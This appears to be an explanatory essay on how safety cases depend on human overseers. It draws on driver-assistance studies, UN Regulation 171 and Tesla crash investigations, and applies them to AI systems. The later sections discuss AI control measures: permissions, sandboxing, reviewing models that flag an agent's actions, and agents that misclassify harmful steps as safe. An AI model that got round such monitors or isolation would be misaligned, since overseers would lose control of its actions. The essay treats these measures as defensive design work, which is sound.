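Suppose a reviewer caught 90% of the old model's errors, and a new model makes a tenth as many. A developer that assumed the reviewer would still catch 90% would report a tenfold gain in safety. If the reviewer now catches only 10%, the remaining harm falls by just one tenth, and the safety case understates it by a factor of nine.

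In this example the better model is still slightly safer overall, but that depends on how good the reviewer was to begin with. If the reviewer had caught 99% of the original model's errors, only 0.1 harmful actions would have got through. If the reviewer then caught only 10% of the better model's errors, 0.9 would get through, nine times as many. The combined system becomes less safe whenever the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. That share can grow most when the reviewer is very good, because it starts out so small.

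The drop from 90% to 10% is deliberately steep. Only experiments can show how far attention falls in practice, but there are good reasons to expect some fall. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action would encounter a harmful one about every 8 hours with the original model, or roughly once a working day, and about every 83 hours with the better model, or once every two working weeks. After a long run of harmless actions, the reviewer comes to expect the next one to be harmless too, and Bainbridge's point about lost practice also applies. An employer may also respond to the lower error rate by giving each reviewer more actions to approve.

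The share of errors a reviewer catches can fall even if the reviewer stays just as alert. Suppose eight of the original ten errors were obvious and two were subtle, and the reviewer caught all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, or nine out of ten. If the developer then eliminates every obvious error and one subtle one, the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, because the reviewer catches the remaining subtle error only half the time.

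For both reasons, a safety case cannot multiply one model's error rate by a catch rate measured on another model's errors. A developer that updates its model has to measure the reviewer's catch rate again, using the new model's errors at close to the rate at which they will occur.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. But being aware of this tendency does not remove it. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so a provider could comply and still have no figure for that share to use in its safety case.

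When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person missed 10% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. But two people who compare the same similar faces and have both learned to trust the system are likely to miss many of the same false matches.

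## Testing whether people behave as the argument assumes

A hospital that assumes its doctors catch 95% of dangerous errors could test whether they do. Car makers have a procedure for this kind of test, in which ordinary drivers meet an unexpected failure and experimenters count how many avoid harm. It comes from RESPONSE 3, a car-industry project partly funded by the European Commission. The project's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) covers advanced driver assistance systems, which help to steer the car or control its speed. The industry wanted a code partly because worries about liability were delaying the sale of these systems. Under the code, a maker can give final proof that drivers can control a system in three ways: a panel of experts, a recommendation from its own development team, or a test with "naive subjects".

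### Twenty passes out of twenty

Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, describe the test with naive subjects. The maker recruits 20 ordinary drivers and sets an objectively measurable pass criterion. Each driver then encounters the fault, and the system passes only if all 20 meet the criterion.

Experimenters cannot let volunteers crash to find out whether they would avoid a collision, so Weitzel (2013), in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions*, identifies the last moment at which braking or steering could still prevent one. Drivers pass if they react before that moment and strongly enough. The danger also has to look real and urgent, since a driver who sees no threat has no reason to react.

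Suppose only 85% of drivers could control the fault. The chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all pass is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 0.04. If all 20 do pass, the maker can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 85% of drivers would cope. Weitzel gives the general formula for the number of drivers, n:

n = log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(share of drivers who can cope)

The table applies the formula at 95% confidence. The last column extends the calculation to a test in which one driver fails.

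| Share of drivers the maker wants to prove | Drivers needed if nobody fails | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 (the code uses 20) | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Under the code, the 20-driver test is sufficient for class C2, although the lower limit for that class in ISO 26262 is 90%. For C1, which starts at 99%, the code describes a statistical proof with volunteers as too much effort.

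Large tests are also hard to pass. If exactly 99% of drivers could control a fault, a test of 29 drivers would have a 75% chance of finishing without a failure, but a test of 299 would have only a 5% chance. To have a good chance of proving that at least 99% of drivers can control a system, its maker needs the true share to be far higher than 99%.

A maker also cannot just repeat a failed test with new drivers. If 85% of drivers actually behave as the argument assumes, a single test of 20 drivers has a 4% chance of passing by luck, but the chance of at least one pass in five tests is 18%. A reviewer should ask how many tests the maker ran and whether it changed the car between them.

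The same arithmetic applies to an AI safety case that relies on "almost all" users noticing an error. Suppose a developer shows 20 people a false answer from a chatbot and all 20 spot it. At 95% confidence, as many as 14% of users could still miss it. To claim with the same confidence that at least 99% of users would spot it, the developer would need to test 299 people without a single miss.

### Can experts replace the volunteers?

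According to Weitzel, makers commonly use expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2, because proving 99% with volunteers takes so many people. Galaske and colleagues tested whether experts' judgements are more consistent than other people's. They recruited 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. Everyone drove through eight critical situations in a simulator and rated how disturbing each was. In some, the steering pulled to the right. In others, an obstacle appeared and the car sounded a warning to take over while the driver was doing a search task on the car's screen.

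In seven of the eight situations, the spread of ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. If the experts were better at judging the danger, their ratings should have been closer together than the other group's. The experts tended to give more severe ratings, but the difference was significant in only three situations. Repeating a situation affected both groups about equally.

Galaske and colleagues did not show that experts misjudge controllability, because a rating of how disturbing a fault feels is not an estimate of how many drivers would crash. But their results give no reason to think that a small panel of experts is more precise than a small group of volunteers. Similarly, a hospital that asked five senior doctors whether their colleagues would notice a wrong dose would have five opinions, but would not have measured whether the colleagues do.

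### Drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at

Volvo researchers tested what drivers do when they suddenly have to intervene after a car has driven almost perfectly. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automated driving. Each spent 30 minutes on a test track supervising a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

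| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instruction to supervise; no reminders | Car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual; reminders to watch the road | 5 drivers hit the obstacle |
| 3, first group | 30 | Classroom training; reminders to watch the road | 7 drivers hit the obstacle |
| 3, second group | 30 | Same training; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 drivers hit the obstacle |

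In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely solved this. From 15 to 10 seconds before the car reached the obstacle, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the later experiments crashed with their eyes on the obstacle.

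Most of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed realised too late that they had to act. Across the later experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for those who did not. The drivers had been given half an hour of classroom training, including a video on how the system fails to detect obstacles, but for some of them this seems to have been outweighed by half an hour of watching the car drive faultlessly.

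A maker that measured only where drivers looked would have concluded that the reminders made supervision safe. To support a claim that drivers will prevent a crash, a test has to record whether they do. Similarly, a hospital's log of how long a letter stays open may show that a doctor had time to read it, but not that the doctor would have corrected a wrong dose.

The comparison between the two groups in the third experiment is less conclusive. With 30 drivers in each group, the results are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from about 16 percentage points lower to about 29 points higher among drivers reminded to hold the wheel. So Victor and colleagues found no evidence that holding the wheel helped, but they could not rule out a useful effect.

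Holding the wheel does seem to matter when the failure is a steering fault. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, a 2021 study of 61 people in a Jeep Cherokee on a closed track, found that hand position significantly affected how well drivers controlled such faults. Drivers holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way, but this doesn't help them detect an obstacle ahead, such as a garbage bag. Evidence that drivers can handle one of these failures should therefore not count as evidence about the other.

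The test track may have made drivers less careful than they would be in traffic, because there were no other cars nearby, test leaders sat in the vehicle, and the obstacles were soft. Some drivers said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% collision rate is therefore not a forecast for public roads. But a maker still could not use these results to claim credit for its drivers, since only 72% avoided the obstacle and C2 requires 90%.

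A driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also distinguishes seeing a hazard from acting on it. Drivers supervising a hands-off Level 2 system made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and closer to a collision, than people driving manually. Automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazard. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed, whereas drivers using the automation more often waited and then reacted.

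In later test-track experiments, some drivers again crashed after a period of highly reliable assisted driving, but none did when an automated system prompted them to take over before the same event. This is encouraging for AI agents that stop to ask for approval at risky steps, but such prompts can't help with steps that an agent wrongly classifies as safe, because it won't ask about those.

### What changes over a month

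The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and recorded them driving on ordinary roads, because half an hour on a track cannot show what people do once they are used to a system.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of these studies. In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 for a month with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to hold the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups of ten drivers each were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The other nine were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

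Volvo had updated the software between groups, and the researchers had begun recruiting people who drove more on highways, so it is unclear why the last group differed. But an earlier IIHS study also found that drivers' behavior changed with experience. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were over twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month of using Pilot Assist as they were at the start.

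The other 2024 study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected none, it showed a visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The study recorded 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles and compared how drivers behaved from week to week.

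| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Escalated alerts fell by 64% because drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did anything unpleasant. Around the alerts that did not escalate, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and they looked away from the road more. After an alert ended, they let go of the wheel about a second sooner than before.

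The alerts were a poor measure of attention in another way. In about half of the cases the researchers could classify, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but apparently was not moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers also silenced 126 alerts with another part of the body, such as a knee. A developer that counts clicks on an "I have checked this" button could likewise record more checks while users read less.

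Mueller and colleagues also conclude that if people learn a system's rules this quickly, better rules could teach them safer habits. The study did not measure whether the new habits led to more crashes. IIHS notes that the effect on safety is hard to judge because lapses became more frequent while each alert became shorter.

One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. An average over all drivers would hide drivers like this one, and a small test could miss them. If one driver in 50 behaves this way, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of including none of them.

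European regulators are considering how much Level 2 systems should be allowed to do, including whether they may start manoeuvres such as lane changes by themselves. According to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented three pieces of work to the responsible United Nations task force in 2025, on tests of Level 2 vehicles (April), the effectiveness of driver monitoring (May), and vehicle controllability and drivers' reactions (July).

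Mütze, writing for the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argues in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that regulators should prohibit both functions at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. This puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as a safety case does.

### Designing a test for people who check AI output

The hospital could adapt the car procedure to its discharge letters. To support its 95% assumption at 95% confidence, it would need doctors to catch 59 dangerous errors in a row, or all but one of 93. The model makes such an error in at most one draft in 100, so collecting 59 natural errors would take at least 5,900 drafts, and someone would still have to find the ones the doctors missed. The hospital could more easily plant known errors of the kinds the model makes and have the software stop those letters from reaching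 patients after a doctor signs them.

The planted errors should still be rare, because doctors would soon start looking for them if every second letter contained one. At a realistic rate of one error in 100 letters, the hospital could ask 59 doctors to read 100 letters each, which would take about 200 hours at two minutes a letter. Proving 99% in the same way would take 299 doctors and about 1,000 hours.

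Testing fewer doctors with more errors each would be cheaper but less informative. Suppose one doctor in ten signs without reading. The overall catch rate could then be no higher than 90%, yet a sample of ten doctors would have a 35% chance of including none of those who don't read. Giving each doctor more letters would not fix this, because the errors one doctor catches reveal little about another doctor's habits.

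The hospital also has to record what doctors do with letters that contain no errors. A doctor who rejected every draft would catch every error, but the software would then be useless. A doctor who changed a correct dose could introduce a new danger. The test should count both missed errors and harmful changes.

Testing warnings and explanations requires a comparison group. The hospital could randomly assign some doctors to see a warning that drafts may contain errors, and others to see each dose next to the passage in the patient's record that supports it. The passage might help a doctor spot a mismatch, or it might make a wrong draft look well supported. To find out, the hospital should include some planted errors in which the software cites a real passage but misreads it.

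Such comparisons need large samples. If a warning raised the catch rate from 90% to 95%, the hospital would need about 430 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if the errors were independent. A pilot with 30 errors per group would probably show no significant difference, but that would not mean the warning was useless. The hospital should not assume the warning works either, given how many of Volvo's trained drivers crashed.

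To measure the effect of experience, the hospital could test some doctors in their first week and others after six months of normal use. Testing the same doctors twice would be simpler, but doctors who found a planted error in the first round might read more carefully in the second. If the doctors tested after six months caught fewer errors, the safety case should use their lower catch rate.

### What volunteers cannot reveal

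An experimenter can truly surprise each participant only once, since someone who has just met a failure may expect another. An earlier failure does not always prepare people for the next one. In the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the obstacle appeared, and 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the obstacle. But participants have had a warning by the second failure, which is one reason tests of rare failures need so many people. Weitzel adds that a maker has to repeat the work for each new version of a system.

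Even a month is short compared with the years people keep a car. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* recruited 120 drivers, many more than the IIHS studies, but they too had the cars for only four weeks. Two of the three Volvo groups were still becoming more distracted in the second half of their month, so a maker that stopped measuring after a month would not know where the trend ended.

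People may also behave differently when they know they are being watched, and the direction is hard to predict. Doctors in a trial might read more carefully than usual to avoid looking careless. Volvo's drivers, by contrast, may have relied on the test leaders to keep them safe. A hospital could reduce the first problem by planting errors during ordinary shifts, with the doctors' general consent but without telling them when.

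The recordings can have gaps. In the Tesla study, glance data were missing for about a third of the alerts that did not escalate, partly because darkness degraded the video and dark sunglasses hid drivers' eyes. Mueller and colleagues found similar patterns when they included incomplete recordings, but the gaps still matter for a safety case because a maker would particularly want to know whether drivers are watching the road at night.

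A sample can support claims only about people like those in it. The Volvo track study used company employees, 12 of the 14 Tesla drivers were men, and the novices in the BMW simulator came from around the company's development centre. None of these groups represents the driving public. A chatbot's users vary even more, and may include children, people reading in a second language and people who are ill. To claim that 95% of each group will notice an error, a developer needs 59 participants from each group, all of whom notice it. A single sample of 59 that included two children would provide almost no evidence about children.

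## Designing so that less depends on the user

A hospital whose doctors miss too many errors can retrain them, or it can change the software so that fewer errors reach them. Safety engineers would start with the software. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, tells designers to remove hazards where they can, guard against those that remain, and use warnings and instructions only for what is left. Article 9 of the EU AI Act lists measures for high-risk systems in the same order: design, controls, then information and training.

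For wrong doses in discharge letters, the hospital's options would be:

1. Remove the hazard. The software copies each dose from the prescribing record, so the model never writes one.
2. Guard against it. The model writes the dose, but the software blocks any letter that disagrees with the record.
3. Warn. A banner tells doctors that drafts may contain errors.

Suppose wrong doses make up 60% of the model's dangerous errors. Copying doses from the record would then cut dangerous errors from one draft in 100 to one in 250. To keep within the limit of one bad letter in 2,000, doctors would have to catch 87.5% of the remaining errors instead of 95%. The hospital could support that figure with 23 catches in a row instead of 59. It would have to test doctors on the errors that remain, which may be harder to spot than wrong doses. It would also have to show that the prescribing record is accurate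 and that the software opens the right patient's entry.

### Why instructions come last

An instruction prevents harm only if the user reads it, understands it and follows it at the right moment. If 20% of the remaining users fail at each step, only about half complete all three. UN Regulation 171, the international rules for approving Level 2 driver assistance, requires carmakers to provide free materials on what a system can and cannot do, but according to its introduction, neither the rules nor the approving authority can guarantee that drivers study and understand them. Even drivers who understand the materials may not act on them. Volvo's trained volunteers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

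Terms of use are weaker still, because many people accept them unread. They may help settle who is responsible after an accident, but a safety case has to show that the accident is unlikely. A developer can cite its terms as evidence that it told users not to ask for medical advice, but it needs data on what users ask before it can claim that they comply.

Users still need instructions because they cannot supervise a system without knowing its limits. The regulation also prohibits manufacturers from misleading customers about those limits. Misleading advertisements can lead users to believe a system does more than its manual says.

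### How a car responds to an inattentive driver

The regulation took effect in September 2024. It requires makers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and its introduction warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better.

It defines a driver as disengaged only when the system determines that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. A daydreaming driver who faces the road may not count as disengaged, because the monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention.

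The car checks the driver's hands and eyes instead. Drivers count as disengaged if they let go of the wheel, or if they turn their eyes or head away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The maker specifies these areas but cannot include the dashboard. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, explains that the European Transport Safety Council proposed this exclusion so that drivers absorbed in a touchscreen would still get a warning. Drivers must look back for at least a fifth of a second to count as attentive again, and makers need a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away.

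The table gives the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away while the car is moving at more than 10 km/h. The distances are for a car travelling at 110 km/h.

| Time since looking away | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 150 metres | Asks the driver to look at the road, normally with a visual signal and a second kind, such as a sound |
| 8 seconds | 240 metres | Repeats the request more intensely, always with sound or vibration |
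| 13 seconds | 400 metres | Tells the driver to take control at once, without assistance |
| 18 seconds | 550 metres | Starts to bring itself to a safe stop |

Drivers who take their hands off the wheel but keep their eyes on the road get more time. The first request can come 10 seconds after they let go, a sound or vibration after 20, and the stop after 30. According to Mütze, the older rules allowed about a minute without hands on the wheel before the system switched itself off. That left a driver who had ignored the warnings in control of a moving car, whereas the new rules make the car stop. A car that can change lanes with the driver's confirmation must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway when this is safe.

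The car must lock the driver out of the system until the next engine start if there is more than one such emergency response, and it may do so sooner. Other rules apply before anything goes wrong. The system can activate only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the monitoring works, and it cannot begin a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about inattention.

Mütze welcomed the eye monitoring but objected to the five seconds. He cited 2006 research in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings allow 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, or five in exceptional cases.

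A maker that follows the regulation no longer has to assume that drivers always watch the road. It has to show that the camera detects drivers who don't, that warnings get them to look back at the road, and that the car can stop safely if they don't respond. If drivers look away for too long 1,000 times and the camera detects 95% of these lapses, it misses 50. If warnings work in 98% of the 950 detected lapses, the car has to stop itself in the other 19. Even a perfect stopping function would not help with the 50 missed lapses, so the maker most needs evidence about the camera, gathered at night and from drivers with different faces and glasses.

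### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts

The countries that apply the regulation have since agreed to two major extensions.

| Version | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hands-on driving; the driver starts or confirms each manoeuvre | In force since September 2024 |
| 2025 amendments | Hands-free driving on highways; manoeuvres that the car starts itself | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
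| 2026 amendments | Manoeuvres that the car starts itself during hands-free driving, and on roads other than highways | Adopted in June 2026 |

The 2025 amendments became binding because no country objected within six months of notification (United Nations, 2025). *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) confirms that the later set was adopted. If the same six-month wait applies, those amendments could not become binding before late December 2026.

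UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), the draft that countries adopted in 2025 with some changes, allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h but requires tighter monitoring of the driver. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the first warning to look at the road must come within 5 seconds of the driver looking away. That limit falls steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, though the car still travels farther before the warning at that speed, about 126 metres compared with 83 at 60 km/h. The system must also react when the driver's gaze hasn't moved for a long time, which could catch some of the drivers who face the road without taking it in.

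Under the same draft, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel at least five seconds before it reaches a foreseeable limit, such as the end of the highway. If the car detects a limit later than that, the manufacturer must show the authority that drivers can still cope. The lockout also comes sooner. After one emergency stop, two orders to take control or three escalated warnings within half an hour, the system is unavailable for at least 30 minutes of driving. The car then displays a request to read the information materials, so the last measure is still an instruction to the driver.

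The main arguments for the extensions are convenience and market access. The regulation's introduction says that Level 2 systems make driving more comfortable and reduce drivers' workload, and that common rules fill a gap by allowing features that older rules did not. Carmakers that sell hands-free systems in the United States can seek approval for similar ones elsewhere. There is also a technical argument for monitoring drivers' eyes instead of their hands. Holding the wheel made no clear difference in Volvo's obstacle test, though it does seem to help with steering faults.

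ETSC opposes the 2026 amendments. In its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), Mütze argues that they blur the line between assistance and automation while the driver remains legally responsible for everything the car does. The driver must watch for long periods and then step in within a split second. ETSC adds that a driver who is watching the road is not necessarily ready to act, and that Europe has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems.

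Norway had a similar reservation when the UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but thought hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This explains why the rules kept changing but does not answer the question about evidence. The working party's chair said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

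The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that confused drivers may mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention, or distrust the systems and switch them off, losing any safety benefit.

### How existing safeguards scored

Besides its month-long driving studies, IIHS rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that, of the first 14 systems IIHS tested, none earned a good rating, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor.

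Engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel, then recorded how each car responded. IIHS expects two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and either a third kind of alert or the start of a slowdown before 20 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car should begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and prevent the system from restarting for the rest of the drive.

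Lexus Teammate, the system rated acceptable, sounded an alert after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, and three took no emergency action.

General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet every requirement for emergencies, but IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* gives it a poor score for driver monitoring. A good emergency response cannot help an inattentive driver if the car does not detect the inattention, so a reviewer who saw only the emergency stop test would overrate the system.

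Each category had at least one system that did well, so carmakers already had the means to fix most of the shortcomings. The ratings cover particular models from 2021 to 2024, and carmakers have changed some of the software since. The ratings also assess design features rather than crashes. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions, so a carmaker cannot assume that the assistance makes up for a weak safeguard.

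IIHS and the UN differ on how much the driver should decide. A good IIHS rating requires the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change, but the UN amendments no longer require this. IIHS also favours systems that let drivers adjust the steering within the lane without the system switching off. In a survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, and cautious drivers may choose different cars from other drivers. Still, the survey suggests that a maker can sometimes keep people involved by giving them something to do, without adding another alarm.

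### Limiting what an AI agent can do

AI developers can apply the same order, beginning with permissions. The developer of a coding agent may instruct programmers to connect it only to a test copy of a database. If the agent has no credentials for the live database, its safety no longer depends on programmers following that instruction. The safety case must instead show that the list of permissions is complete and stays correct after updates. An agent without direct access might still reach the live data through another program that has it.

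An agent can work in an isolated environment, such as a virtual computer with copies of files and no connection to the company's network, so that a mistaken deletion destroys only a copy. The safety case then doesn't have to assume that someone will stop a bad command in time. Instead, the developer has to show that the isolation holds and that someone or something checks whatever leaves the environment, because code that did no harm in isolation can still do harm once the company runs it on a live system.

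If either measure is too restrictive, the safety case can end up depending on user behavior again. When an agent cannot finish ordinary work, users may grant it broader access, as the programmer with the live database did. The developer should therefore test whether people can do their jobs within the default limits, or else let only an administrator change them.

### Asking less often, and checking automatically

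A purchasing agent that requests approval for every step depends on an employee reading hundreds of requests with equal care. The developer can require approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a new supplier, and let the agent draft orders or compare prices without it. This is close to what the Singapore guidance recommends.

The safety case must then show that the agent correctly sorts its actions into reversible and irreversible ones. An email is irreversible once someone has read it, and a deleted file is recoverable only if the backup works. An order that the buyer can cancel within 24 hours is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time, which is another assumption about the user. Several reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one, as when an agent places 50 small orders that together empty the budget.

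UN Regulation 171 has useful rules for the requests that remain. The car may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and must not begin it unless the driver confirms. A purchasing agent could likewise explain the reason for a payment and treat silence as a refusal.

Automatic review can replace many user approvals. A second model examines each proposed action and lets it through, blocks it or refers it to a person. The developer no longer has to assume that a tired employee reads every request, but must show how many harmful actions the second model catches and how many harmless ones it stops.

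Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and the reviewing model catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 109 actions, of which one in 12 is harmful. If the software blocks them all, it interrupts the agent needlessly about 100 times, and one harmful action still gets through. If an employee decides on the flagged actions and wrongly approves a third of the harmful ones, four get through, including the one the model missed. The design still depends on the employee, but for about 109 decisions instead of 10,000.

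A reviewing model is much easier to test than a person. The developer can run it on thousands of planted errors in a day, while tests with doctors are slow because doctors get bored. But a reviewing model that shares its training with the agent may miss the agent's mistakes, so the test has to use mistakes that this agent makes in practice.

### Age checks and long sessions

A chatbot's terms may require users to be adults. A developer that relies on those terms assumes that children will not sign up, or will admit their age. An age check replaces that assumption with a measurable claim about how many children the check recognises.

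Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 50,000 of them under 18, and software that estimates age recognises 90% of those children. The other 5,000 still get the adult version. If the software also mistakes 5% of adults for children, 47,500 adults get the restricted version, compared with 45,000 children. Many of those adults will complain, which puts pressure on the developer to loosen the check, and a looser check misses more children.

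The developer must report both error rates and show that the restricted version is safer for children. For some hazards, it can avoid the need to know a user's age by giving everyone the safer behaviour.

Someone who has talked to a chatbot for hours may find it hard to notice that the conversation has gone wrong. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. This still relies on the user to act on the reminder, and on the operator to know the user's age.

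Stronger measures change what the product does. The developer could have the model re-read its safety instructions at intervals, start a fresh conversation after a set length, or end the session. The safety case then doesn't have to assume that users stop in time, but it must show that the software tracks use across separate conversations. It must also show that the model behaves as well in the fifth hour as in the first, which single-question tests cannot establish.

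The system must also end a session safely. A car that simply switched off its steering would endanger an inattentive driver, and a chatbot that cut off a person in distress could make matters worse. The developer would have to show that the chatbot's last message directs such a person to human help. An agent that reaches a time limit halfway through a transfer between two accounts must be able to complete or reverse it.

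Any of these measures can lead people to check less, just as a more accurate model can. If the hospital adds software that blocks wrong doses, it has to test its doctors again with that software running.

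## What crashes revealed about assumptions about drivers

Crashes on public roads show what drivers do on ordinary trips, unlike experiments, in which volunteers know they are being studied. Investigators can compare this behavior with what the maker expected. In the United States, the NTSB determines the probable cause of selected crashes and recommends changes. It does not assign blame, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. NHTSA looks for safety defects, and its investigations can lead to recalls.

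Crash reports leave out drivers who did not crash, but the cars' records often show that an assumption about the driver had been false for most of the trip.

### Williston: limits that existed only in the manual

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, at 74 mph (about 120 km/h), and neither he nor the car braked. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic, so it depended on him to see the truck.

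Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, to stay fully attentive, and to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calls such instructions "soft constraints" and limits imposed by the car "hard constraints". For example, Autopilot would not start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt. But it worked on the highway near Williston, where trucks could turn across the traffic, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. The car already used maps and a camera to classify roads, so Tesla could have restricted automatic steering to the highways the manual specified.

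Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It gave seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of them with a chime. The warnings never escalated to the second, louder chime because touching the wheel restarted the sequence, so a count of ignored warnings alone would have made him look like a cooperative driver.

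The NTSB concluded that either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the crash. It determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. Autopilot's design contributed because it let the car driver stop supervising for long periods and use the system in ways the manual warned against. Investigators could not establish why he was inattentive.

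NHTSA found no defect in the car's crash-avoidance systems, because none of the manufacturers it contacted had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic. The two agencies' conclusions are compatible, since no part of the car had broken, but its safety depended on the driver paying attention and it did little to ensure that. ISO 21448 covers this kind of shortfall.

The NTSB asked Tesla and five other makers to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged. Tesla shortened the time before warnings and began to lock drivers out after three warnings, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. Two years later, according to Fortune (2019), Tesla had never responded to the NTSB's recommendation.

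### Mountain View and Delray Beach: the same assumption again

In March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the wedge of pavement in front of an exit ramp. The car hit a barrier at about 71 mph and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a phone game and relied too much on Autopilot. It also lists the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

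This driver knew about the fault. The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* reports that the car had steered towards the same spot days earlier and he had corrected it. He had also told relatives that this had happened there several times. Makers often assume that users who know a system's weaknesses will watch for them. He had done so on at least one earlier trip, and that success may have reassured him that he would catch the error again.

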